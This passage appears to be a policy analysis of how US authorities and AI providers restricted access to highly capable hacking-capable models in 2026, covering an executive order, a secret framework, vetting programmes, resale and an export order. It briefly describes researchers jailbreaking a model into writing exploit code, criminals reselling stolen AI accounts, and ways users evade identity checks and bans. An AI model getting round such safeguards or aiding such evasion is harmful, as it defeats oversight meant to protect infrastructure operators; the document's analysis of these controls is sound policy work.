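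Restricting these models by sector is also difficult because they are general-purpose. The same model can draft letters, plan deliveries and break into networks, so barring a business from using it blocks harmless uses along with dangerous ones. Providers can instead block only the dangerous abilities for most customers. This restricts abilities rather than users, and it depends on how well the provider knows its users.

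Even well-drawn sectors would not help if licensing were the wrong tool for the harm. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, a Stanford essay by Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, calls this "regulatory mismatch" and uses biological weapons as its example. Making one requires a laboratory and raw materials as well as advice. Guha and colleagues argue that if downloadable models are likely to multiply faster than suitable laboratories and suppliers, controlling the laboratories and suppliers may be more effective. They also doubted that language models added much, and showed that browsing Wikipedia gave pointers substantially similar to those in a widely reported MIT experiment with chatbots. That doubt was about 2023 models and has weakened as models have improved. The point about laboratories holds however good the model is, but it applies less well to hacking, where an attacker needs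 little more than a computer and skill, and a capable model supplies the skill. Restricting models is therefore better suited to preventing hacking than biological weapons, at least as long as attackers can't get an equivalent model elsewhere.

### Executive Order 14409

The US government's 2026 policy began with concern about hacking. On 30 April it told Anthropic that it opposed the company's plan to give about 70 more organisations access to Mythos, according to AI Law Wiki's *White House Opposes Anthropic Mythos* (2026), which cites Bloomberg and the Wall Street Journal. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which includes a part on new models (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026).

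1. Agencies develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability and a threshold. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides which models cross it and become "covered frontier models".
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model still in development is covered.
3. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
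4. The developer and the government together select the trusted partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The closest the order comes to a sector preference is a separate provision that instructs the Department of Homeland Security to help operators of critical infrastructure get security tools, including covered models "where appropriate". It gives rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as examples. These are probably among the organisations least able to run such a model without outside contractors, and the order has no rule on contractors.

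Trump's order also states that nothing in its section on new models authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. The White House said on social media, PBS reported, "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models". Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* points out that Trump had little choice, because the order invokes no statute and courts would quickly have stopped a compulsory scheme without one.

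According to the same analysis, the 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, although many reports described them as a review before public release. The order doesn't limit how long the partners may then have the model to themselves or set terms for anyone else's access, so in principle a covered model might never reach the public.

The voluntary design also has gaps. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) said dangerous models could escape review if major developers declined to take part, the criteria were too narrow, or 30 days was too short to find the risks. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* described the benchmark as a useful start. If the government can measure when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold, it has a better basis for review than Biden's order offered,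 and Congress could later build a mandatory system on it.

### The unpublished framework

The order gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. On 3 August a White House official said the agencies had met the deadline but would not publish the result. The order classified only the benchmark and threshold, and observers had expected to see the rest. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), the official said that the other parts being unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

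Outsiders know the framework's contents from people who attended White House briefings the next day. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), a covered model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The framework does not clearly define the last two terms. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it, and even the developer's employees have limited access. Officials from several agencies conduct the review, and no single office is in charge.

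This definition has the weaknesses of both a moving threshold and official judgement. It also excludes open models, and the framework reportedly rules out any interpretation that would restrict them after release. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, noted that this leaves out the models that worry Washington most, the open-weight releases from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI that come close to the American frontier. The exclusion may also displease American open-weight developers, some of whom fear that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval. The administration was already considering extending the framework to open models, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026).

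In September, Trump and six developers, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed on further commitments. These kept the self-regulatory approach and focused on independent audits and internal controls at the companies, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

### Who chose the trusted partners

Before the summer, Anthropic and OpenAI decided for themselves who could use their most capable models. In July, CNBC reported that Gold Eagle, the government's new clearinghouse for software flaws, would gain authority over which partners got each new model, and that companies would need Washington's agreement before adding any. The White House denied the report. An official said the administration does not approve releases and that "Decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies" (Quartz, 2026).

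Documents from a lawsuit cast doubt on that denial. The legal group Protect Democracy sued on 1 September for the framework's text, the names of participating companies and the legal basis (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). On 30 October the government replied that it was withholding everything it had found, 30 records totalling 60 pages. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, it did so despite a September agreement with the group.

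Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the index the government had to supply of the records it was withholding. One record is the framework itself, seven pages dated 31 July. Another 28 are messages to AI companies, nearly all e-mails, that identify trusted partners "cleared for pre-release access" to a covered model. The government says it withheld these messages because the names come from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted for national security purposes.

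Companies sent in lists of customers, and officials wrote back with the names they had cleared. The White House can still call this voluntary, since no law obliged a company to send a list. But a company that had just watched the government force Anthropic's models off the market would probably not have ignored the answer. Officials were also clearing names before they had finished writing the rules for doing so. The first message is from 25 June, five weeks before the framework was finished and the day before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request.

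### Eligibility, deadlines and appeals

The encryption controls of the 1990s were burdensome, but an exporter could at least look them up. The comparison with 2026 is unflattering.

| | Encryption relief for banks, 1998 | Early access to capable models, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who qualified | Published definition of a financial institution | "Trusted partners", with no published definition |
| Where | 44 listed countries | Unknown, including whether foreign governments qualify |
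| Time allowed | One technical review per product; exporters told to allow 40 days for encryption applications | Up to 30 days for the government's access; no limit on the partners' exclusive period |
| Appeal | To a senior Commerce Department official | None published |
| Public record | Yearly counts of applications, approvals and denials | An index of withheld messages |

Because there were no selection criteria, would-be partners had to rely on contacts. The law firm A&O Shearman advised companies to engage "proactively" with the agencies to improve their chances of selection, according to Just Security. Unlike a large bank, a rural hospital usually can't afford that kind of advice.

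The administration cleared GPT-5.6 for general release twelve days after the limited launch, but no deadline required it to act that quickly. A hospital that wanted to use the model had no release date to plan around.

An excluded organisation also had little to appeal against. The order, like most executive orders, includes a clause that it creates no rights enforceable in court. And if the companies officially make all the decisions, as the White House maintains, a court has no government decision to review. Because the arrangement is voluntary, companies avoid a licensing law and officials avoid the duties that usually come with one, such as giving reasons for a refusal.

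### The argument over discretion

Dean Ball, who advised the Trump White House on AI policy in 2025, concluded within weeks that the order had created an involuntary licensing system. In *What Should Be Done* (2026), published by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, he wrote that nobody knew the requirements for getting a licence. He thought even the administration did not know which safety standards a model as capable as Mythos would have to meet for broad release.

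In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner argues that secret rules could be abused. Hypothetically, the administration could name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out its Democratic counterpart, and nobody outside would know. The withheld index does not show which partners officials cleared, so there is no public evidence of favouritism or of its absence. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and he wants Congress to give presidents a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override.

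The administration has defended secrecy on grounds of national security and because the framework will change with the technology. Both reasons have some force. Publishing the benchmark would help developers stay just under the threshold, and publishing the list of partners would expose companies' customers and might tell attackers which banks and utilities lacked the new tools. Discretion is also faster, since no statute could realistically have been in place two months after Anthropic announced Mythos. The investors and executives who spoke to Axios in June preferred fixed rules to ad hoc decisions, but one of them, Dan Shipper, who runs an AI subscription service, called the government's involvement "super important".

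These reasons justify much less secrecy than the administration has imposed. Telling a hospital what it must show to qualify doesn't reveal how the NSA tests a model, and setting a deadline for answering applications doesn't help anyone cheat on a benchmark. The groups that signed ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from Americans for Prosperity on the right to Public Citizen on the left, accepted that the government might withhold some portions of the framework but asked it to publish the standards, requirements and structure. They also warned that a framework known only to the largest companies would entrench those companies' models. That the framework keeps changing is a reason to publish each version with a date, as the Commerce Department did when it revised its encryption rules three times between 1996 and 2000.

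## Checking who is using a hosted model

Even a precise definition of a hospital has no effect until someone checks whether a particular customer is one. With a hosted model, the provider has to do the checking, because every request passes through its servers. Banks have long had to verify who their customers are before serving them, a practice known as "know your customer", or KYC. AI companies now do something similar through trusted-access programmes, which give vetted users model capabilities withheld from the public. Most of these programmes concern hacking, and none sorts customers mainly by sector, but they are the best evidence on whether a provider could enforce a sector-based restriction.

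### What each step proves

A provider that wants to control who uses a model has six steps available, and each one leaves something unproved.

| Step | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Account | The same login sent these requests | Who was at the keyboard |
| Identity document or company record | The person or company exists | What they intend, and whether the company does the work it describes |
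| Proof of sector | A regulator or registry lists the organisation | Whether this use has anything to do with that sector |
| Granted permissions | The provider and the customer's administrator both allowed this login to use the ability | Whether the login is still in the right hands |
| Usage monitoring | What the account asked and what the model answered | What the user did with the answer |
| Revocation | This account can ask nothing more | Whether the user has another account, and what the user already learned |

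Linking requests to an account is easier than establishing who the user is. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) found that four large providers, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon, all tie requests to an authenticated account and keep traceable logs, but that this is not full know-your-customer (KYC) verification in the regulatory sense. The records also contain only what the provider asked for. When a government order in June 2026 depended on users' nationality, Anthropic had no way to sort its users by nationality.

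Anthropic goes further for its security programme. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, an individual must have a physical government photo ID ready and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. These checks stop people who won't attach their name to a request, and they make it harder to return after a ban. They can't reveal intent, since a criminal may have a valid passport.

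A sector-based restriction would depend most on checking a customer's sector, but these programmes use that check least. Anthropic asks for a listing in a sector registry only from critical infrastructure operators that want access for an in-house red team, meaning staff authorised to attack their own organisation's systems to find weaknesses. It also warns that operating critical infrastructure does not by itself qualify anyone for the highest tier. It mostly wants to know what security work a team does and whether the team can keep the tool safe. A sector listing should be fairly easy to check for banks and hospitals, which regulators license individually, and much harder for sectors such as food or commercial property. Even a genuine bank charter does not show whether the employee logged in today is doing the bank's work.

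Permissions limit access to particular people within an organisation. Both Anthropic and OpenAI leave the extra abilities switched off for most business customers until an administrator assigns them to chosen staff or projects. Cloud providers already offer customers tools for this. With Amazon's Identity and Access Management, for example, a bank can let its security team call a model that its marketing team can't. Before Anthropic extends its own approval to a customer's cloud account, the customer's administrator must run a command inside the account to prove control of it.

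The earlier steps don't show what people do with their access, so monitoring has to follow them. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* sets a 30-day default for keeping the data of anyone who uses the company's Mythos models. Monitoring requirements can also limit who gets access. An October 2026 version of the guide to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* explains that most customers of Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting AI models, could not join the program because Bedrock did not yet support human review of automated safety alerts.

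A provider can revoke access quickly when it knows which account to close. Ansari rates the inference-time "off-switch", which can suspend a running deployment, as already deployable. Fifteen of the twenty mechanisms in the study have commercial versions in use, but they are reliable only if the company running the model cooperates and the user has low to medium skill. None of them was adequate against a state that runs the model itself.

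### Glasswing, and one model under two names

Project Glasswing limited Claude Mythos Preview to a closed list of about 50 organisations, which used it to search their own software for flaws. By June they had found more than 10,000 that they rated high or critical in severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic then admitted about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries, adding industries that the original group had covered poorly, such as power, water and healthcare. It estimated that, for most partners, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. Every new partner had to meet security requirements first. Anthropic declined to name the new partners, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026), so outsiders could not check how well they met its criteria.

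The list of 200 partners was far too short by Anthropic's own estimate. The company wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. If the number is only 200,000, the list covered one in a thousand.

Anthropic responded by releasing the same model in two versions. Fable 5, launched on 9 June for general use, blocked some risky requests about hacking and biology and passed them to an older model. Mythos 5, which was less restricted, went only to vetted users. Anthropic expected the filters to trigger in under 5% of sessions and acknowledged that they would sometimes block harmless requests, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic kept the two versions when it released 5.2 in November. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored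 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, a gap Anthropic attributes to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened.

A public user who doesn't need the dangerous abilities therefore loses very little, at least on that test. The bakery that a sector-based restriction would exclude can use Fable to plan its orders without proving anything about itself. The provider also has far fewer people to check, because only those who want the blocked abilities have to apply.

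The filters work only if they recognise a dangerous request, and anyone who gets one past them has not had to prove their identity. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards strong and precise enough for general release. Fable came out a week later, and the conservative tuning of its filters suggests that Anthropic gave up some precision to make them strong enough.

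### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI instead started with many lightly vetted users. In April it planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). According to TechInformed, OpenAI argued that attackers were already using AI to improve phishing and speed up malware development, so limiting the best tools to a few selected organisations would leave most defenders behind. It also rejected unrestricted release.

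The programme, now called Daybreak, has two tiers above ordinary use. Daybreak Blue relaxes the safeguards on some general models for defensive work, and Daybreak Red adds models trained for security testing. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often the company's models complied with advanced requests, such as building a chain of exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw). The public version of GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them, the same model with Blue access completed 2.0%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber, available only in Red, completed 95.0%.

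A dishonest applicant who got into Blue in August gained almost nothing on the most dangerous requests, so OpenAI could tolerate some mistakes in vetting Blue applicants and save its scrutiny for Red. It has since become more cautious with Blue, keeping its standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol for Blue users and relaxing them only for Red.

| Tier | Who may apply | What the applicant must show | Users allowed |
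|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Identity or business record, a description of the security work, basic account security | No default limit |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations | Professional testing record, background checks, devices the organisation controls | 75 |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations | Authority to test vital systems, and tasks that the tier below blocks | 25 |
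| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Identity and intended use; individuals also need a physical security key | None stated |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Separate approval and stronger verification | None stated |

Anthropic aims to answer Defense applications in two days and Red Team applications in two weeks, though demand was delaying Red Team answers in December. It sets no target for Specialized Access, where it reviews every applicant in depth with the US government. This joint review seems to conflict with the White House's position, which it insisted on in July, that companies alone decide who gets their models. However, the review covers only the top tier, so it is narrower than the control over whole partner lists that Constantin described.

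### A worked example of screening

Suppose 1,000,000 people apply for access and 1,000 of them are illegitimate. The provider's check catches 95% of the illegitimate applicants and wrongly refuses 2% of the rest.

- Of the 1,000 illegitimate applicants, the check refuses 950 and admits 50.
- Of the 999,000 honest applicants, it refuses 19,980 and admits 979,020.

The check is good by most standards, and only about one in 19,600 of the people it admits is illegitimate. But it refuses 21 honest people for every illegitimate one it catches, because nearly everyone is honest and even a small error rate among them produces many wrongful refusals.

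Providers can reduce wrongful refusals by letting people reapply, as Anthropic does after seven days. If everyone refused in the example reapplies once, and the check's errors are independent each time, the number of honest people shut out falls from 19,980 to about 400, but the number of illegitimate users admitted rises from 50 to about 98. In practice the errors would not be independent, because a forged document that failed once will probably fail again and an honest person without a passport will be refused twice. Keeping a record of earlier attempts makes it easier to stop forgers, but it doesn't help people without passports.

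With a closed list of 100 large organisations, by comparison, the provider can examine each one thoroughly and may well make no mistakes. But if each has 2,000 staff with access, and one in 1,000 of them would misuse it or pass it on, the same rate as among the applicants, that makes 200 people, four times as many as the open check let through. The true rate may be lower, since employees of a vetted bank are probably more trustworthy than strangers who apply online, but a list of only 100 organisations can still give 200,000 people access.

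Limiting the number of users per organisation changes the expected number of leakers more than better background checks on organisations would. With Anthropic's cap of 75, the same 100 organisations have 7,500 users, of whom seven or eight would leak at the same rate. With a cap of 25, two or three would. The example leaves out how much harm each person does. One person who passes a login to a criminal group may matter more than fifty who are merely curious, and the provider's chance of noticing depends on monitoring.

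### Resale and leaks by approved users

Outsiders can use an approved customer's account without the customer's consent. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (February 2025) describes how a group it calls Storm-2139 got into customers' AI service accounts using login credentials the customers had accidentally exposed. The group then altered what the services would do and resold the access. The customers were legitimate, so a better identity check at sign-up would not have helped.

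This explains why the programmes have such demanding requirements for account security. Anthropic makes approved organisations replace their API keys, which programs use to log in, at least every seven days, and will stop accepting API keys even for its lowest tier on 15 December 2026. OpenAI required individual users to have a physical security key by 1 October. A stolen password is useless without the device, and one device is hard to sell to many buyers at once.

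Providers use contracts to prohibit deliberate resale. OpenAI forbids Daybreak users to resell or proxy their access, or to build it into anything their customers use. Anthropic removes organisations that serve customers without its approval. These terms deter companies with a reputation to lose and give the provider grounds for closing an account, but the provider still has to detect the resale. A resold account tends to have more users and more varied requests than its owner's business would explain, though a careful reseller can hide some of that. An approved customer might also send huge numbers of queries to train a copy of the model, which is a different problem from letting the wrong person in.

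OpenAI and Anthropic both let approved firms pass on the results of a restricted model's work to customers. Under OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026), security firms such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks can use the restricted models to protect their customers, but only the firms have access to the models. Anthropic argues in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that the greatest risk comes from letting a user steer the model directly. A customer who receives only a suggested patch cannot ask the model for an exploit. Anthropic has therefore not opened applications for products that would let outside customers prompt the model themselves.

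This arrangement is quite useful for a sector-based restriction. The software company that maintains a hospital's records could be the vetted party, and the hospital would get repaired software without its staff using the model. The arrangement is not fully secure, because a list of flaws in a widely used program would also interest someone who wants to attack its other users, and the provider has to check that customers own the code they submit.

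Public evidence on the scale of resale is thin. On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cybersecurity agency, reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), attackers were combining automated tools with either cheap open models or illicitly resold access to hosted ones. The agency did not say how many attacks used each. It found the attacks faster and cheaper but not novel, and thought that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. Resold access was therefore on the market by late 2026, but the statement is not evidence that buyers were getting the abilities reserved for vetted users, and much of what they bought may have been ordinary access.

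### Two studies of access bans in 2023

Researchers have measured what happened in two cases from 2023 when ChatGPT was off limits to whole countries. Models were much weaker then, and companies enforced such bans mainly by location, so these cases don't test the identity checks in use now.

OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in several countries, including China and Russia. In *Where There's a Will There's a Way*, Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024) asked whether scientists there used it anyway. Early versions of ChatGPT overused certain words, such as "delve", so the researchers had it polish a set of abstracts and trained a classifier to tell the polished versions from the originals. They then ran the classifier on papers from three preprint servers. By August 2023, about 12.6% of preprints showed signs of ChatGPT, and use was 7.7% higher in countries without legal access than in those with it.

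That does not mean the ban encouraged use. Scientists who write in English as a foreign language have more reason to want their prose polished, and many of them work in the restricted countries. The classifier could also make mistakes, and some authors may have had a co-author abroad polish the text. But if the restriction had worked, use in those countries should have been close to zero. The pattern appeared before any major Chinese model was widely available, so legal substitutes can't account for much of it.

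On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked Italian users until 28 April. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, in Italy and other European countries. Italian output fell by about half in the first two business days after the ban and then recovered. Google searches for ways to get around internet blocks rose, as did use of Tor, a network that hides where a user is connecting from.

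The drop in productivity during Italy's ban may not be reliable evidence that programmers lost a tool and had it back within days. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), a later study by the same researchers, covered more than 36,000 GitHub users and found more mixed results. Less experienced programmers in Italy briefly produced more and better code during the ban, while experienced ones did worse on routine tasks. The evidence that people evaded the ban doesn't depend on the productivity result.

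A photo ID and a hardware key are much harder to get past than a block on Italian internet addresses, but the motive for evasion would be the same. The people evading these bans were scientists tidying their English and programmers writing code, who found the tool useful and saw nothing wrong in using it. A sector-based restriction would put millions of ordinary firms in the same position. Some would pay a reseller, and their money would help sustain a market that criminals also use. A restriction confined to hacking abilities creates far less of that demand, since most people never ask for them.

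### Privacy and exclusion

Identity checks require people to hand over passports and selfies, and monitoring requires them to let the provider keep their queries. For a security team, the queries are more sensitive, because a month of them may reveal its employer's weak points. Anyone who broke into the provider's records would get both the identity documents and the queries. Ansari also notes that monitoring individual queries affects users' privacy more directly than monitoring how companies train their models, and that the law on query monitoring is underdeveloped.

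Providers can reduce the exposure. Anthropic is preparing a system that runs automated monitoring on data stored in the customer's own infrastructure, and some customers who already have an exemption from data retention can keep it in the meantime. Limiting identity checks to people who want dangerous abilities, such as a security tester who wants an exploit, helps more because everyone else can stay unverified. A sector-based restriction on whole models rules this out, since every user must prove membership of a permitted sector before using the model. Supporters of such a rule would have to argue that the danger justifies identifying even people with harmless requests, such as a nurse who wants a leaflet summarized.

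The other complaint is about who gets left out and who decides. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described selective access as a new centre of power, in which AI companies help to choose which defenders have the best tools. Independent researchers can't apply for Red Team Access or Daybreak Red, however skilled they are. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation needs at least a year of business registration, two certified testers and a recent client document, which excludes new firms, however good. Anthropic's October guide also listed reasons for refusing an organisation, including a country's legal environment and the risk that a government could compel access. It promised more caution towards organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, whereas a government would probably put defence near the top of its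 list of favoured sectors.

Both companies have tried to soften this. Anyone refused can still use the general models. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* committed $1 billion in September to subsidised access, training and support for defenders of essential services, and Anthropic's August announcement included $35 million in credits for securing open-source software. Volunteers who maintain such software may apply for Defense Access as individuals, so they don't need to belong to a sector. These measures are reasonable answers to the objections about cost and the lower tiers, but they don't answer the objection about power. The companies also decide who gets the money and credits, and a refused organisation mostly has to hope that the same company will decide differently later.

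### Whom the checks excluded, for how long, and at what cost

The checks keep out people who will not identify themselves, people who can't show professional security work, and nearly everyone without a serious reason to want the blocked abilities. It is unknown whether they keep out determined criminals. The guides to the two programmes set out criteria but give no counts of refusals or revocations, so outsiders can't calculate the error rates assumed in the screening example.

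In June 2026, Anthropic expected that many other companies would have models of Mythos's class within six to twelve months, and that some might release them without safeguards. Even a very good check at one provider therefore restricts access to a given level of ability for roughly that long, which is enough only if the rule is meant to give defenders a head start.

The burden on approved users is modest for a large company, which waits two days to a few weeks and needs tighter account security, but heavy for a small company that lacks the paperwork. A sector-based restriction would extend this burden to every user of the model.

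People can evade identity checks by lying on applications, sharing access from inside an approved organization, stealing logins or renting them from resellers. The provider can act against all of these, which is more than officials could do about Fortify in 1997. Identity checks on a hosted model therefore work reasonably well for slowing the spread of a few dangerous abilities. Using them to confine an entire useful model to a handful of sectors would be harder, because far more people would try to get around them and would have more plausible reasons for wanting access. No provider has tried this.

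## The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep foreigners from using its two most capable models, and gave it about 90 minutes to comply. The order restricted people by nationality, not by sector, but two weeks later officials exempted a list of organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. For a few days that list worked much like a sector-based restriction.

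### Eighteen days

Anthropic launched Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5 for vetted users on 9 June. A person close to the company said that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

Researchers at Amazon then found a way past Fable's safeguards, known as a jailbreak. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could use one of them. The government learned of their report.

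At 5:21pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. The letter required the company to get an individual licence before exporting either model to any destination, or transferring it to any "foreign person" anywhere, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). The requirement included deemed exports, which are releases of controlled technology to foreigners inside the United States that the law treats as exports. Anthropic's foreign engineers therefore lost access too. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for any breach, and the company had 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer (2026), a law firm.

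Anthropic could not tell foreign users from American ones in that time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

More time would have solved only part of the problem. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) notes that people also reach a model indirectly, through sales software, coding tools and automated agents that pass requests to it. An American firm with one Canadian programmer would have to know which of its tools called Fable and whether the programmer used them. Checking passports wouldn't be enough either, because US export rules generally treat permanent residents like citizens. Someone with a French passport and a green card may use controlled technology, but the passport doesn't show the green card. Anthropic later changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship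 and nationality.

Over the following two weeks, Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost daily. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

On 26 June, after evaluating the "diversion risks" (the chance that the technology would end up in the wrong hands), Lutnick sent a second letter allowing Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 without a licence to the organisations named in an annex, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The exemption also covered those organisations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own, according to Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* (2026). The exemption did not cover Fable.

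Exempting the foreign employees removed the problem that had made Anthropic switch the models off. Anyone who belonged to a listed organisation qualified, so nobody had to establish an individual's nationality. Anthropic had vetted its Glasswing partners long before, which probably made the list much quicker to write.

The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Some former Mythos users did not regain access. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company was still coordinating with the government on access for the remaining Glasswing partners, both domestic and foreign. Officials therefore still had some influence over who could use Mythos after the legal requirement ended.

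Anthropic had also made concessions. It trained a new safety classifier, a small AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also stopped harmless requests more often during routine coding. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Lutnick wrote on X that the two weeks of work was meant to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026).

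### The limited release of GPT-5.6

On the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said officials had asked it to do so. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news" on social media, because the company had planned to open the model to everyone that day. On 8 July the administration agreed to a broad launch.

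| | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status when officials stepped in | On general sale | In use by vetted partners | Not yet released |
| Instrument | Letter requiring a licence | The same letter | A request |
| Who could use it meanwhile | Nobody outside the company | Nobody outside at first, then listed organisations | A small group of partners |
| Time until officials relented | 18 days | 14 days for listed organisations, 18 for the licence rule as a whole | 12 days |

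The request to OpenAI achieved selective access immediately and caused much less disruption, because no customer had yet built anything on GPT-5.6. A government can admit some users and exclude others far more easily before launch than after.

The request had no legal force, but the Center for American Progress is certain that OpenAI took note of what had happened to Anthropic. OpenAI gave a different reason in public, calling the limited launch a "short-term step" and the best route to wider release while it helped the administration develop a repeatable process.

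### What an is-informed letter is

On 12 June, Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, with which the Commerce Department privately tells one company that it needs a licence for exports that the published rules would otherwise allow. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to makers of chips and chip equipment, naming particular customers in China, and often follows them with a public rule. Nvidia received such letters in 2025.

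The method is fast because few people have to agree. When a company applies for an export licence, the State, Defense and Energy departments review the application too. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that the Anthropic letter had not gone through this review and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

Lutnick gave two legal grounds. The first was section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. Section 4817 also requires an interagency process and public notice. On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether he had followed these requirements (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*,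 2026, from Rep. Liccardo's office). Kessler did not really answer them in his testimony a month later, because he described is-informed letters in general, not whether a control based on section 4817 may skip the steps that section requires.

The second ground was section 744.22(b) of the export regulations. It lets BIS require a licence for particular exports when there is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give this concern a factual basis. But the firm knows of no earlier case in which the department used such grounds to cover every foreign person, regardless of country or purpose.

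The government could reasonably reply that people would get around a ban limited to Russia, as they got around the 2023 blocks on ChatGPT. Anyone with an account can use a hosted model, and a Russian officer can get an account through Canada. However, the same officer could also borrow or buy an American's account, and the order left Americans free to use the models, so a user's nationality is a poor guide to who will end up with access.

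### Is using a model an export?

When a programmer in Toronto sends Fable a question, the weights stay on a server and only the question and the answer cross the border. BIS issued advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 concluding that remote use of software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Mayer Brown notes that cloud companies have widely relied on these opinions, which were still on the bureau's website when Lutnick sent his letter.

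If BIS was aiming at the models' offensive output and not claiming power over AI models generally, the order was far too broad, because it stopped every use of both models, including a foreign user's request for help with a letter. Mayer Brown mentions that reading of the order. A defender could similarly argue that Mythos differs from the software of 2014 because its answer may be a working exploit, and sending that abroad looks much more like exporting something dangerous than letting a foreigner use a spreadsheet does.

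It is also unclear whether BIS can control a model under export law, which covers goods, software and "technology", defined as information needed to develop, produce or use another item. Lutnick's letter did not identify that other item. The Biden-era rule that BIS abandoned in 2025 covered a model's weights, which are at least a file that someone could send.

An agency can change its position on its own rules, but US courts usually expect it to acknowledge and explain the change. A private letter giving one company 90 minutes to comply is a poor way to make such a change.

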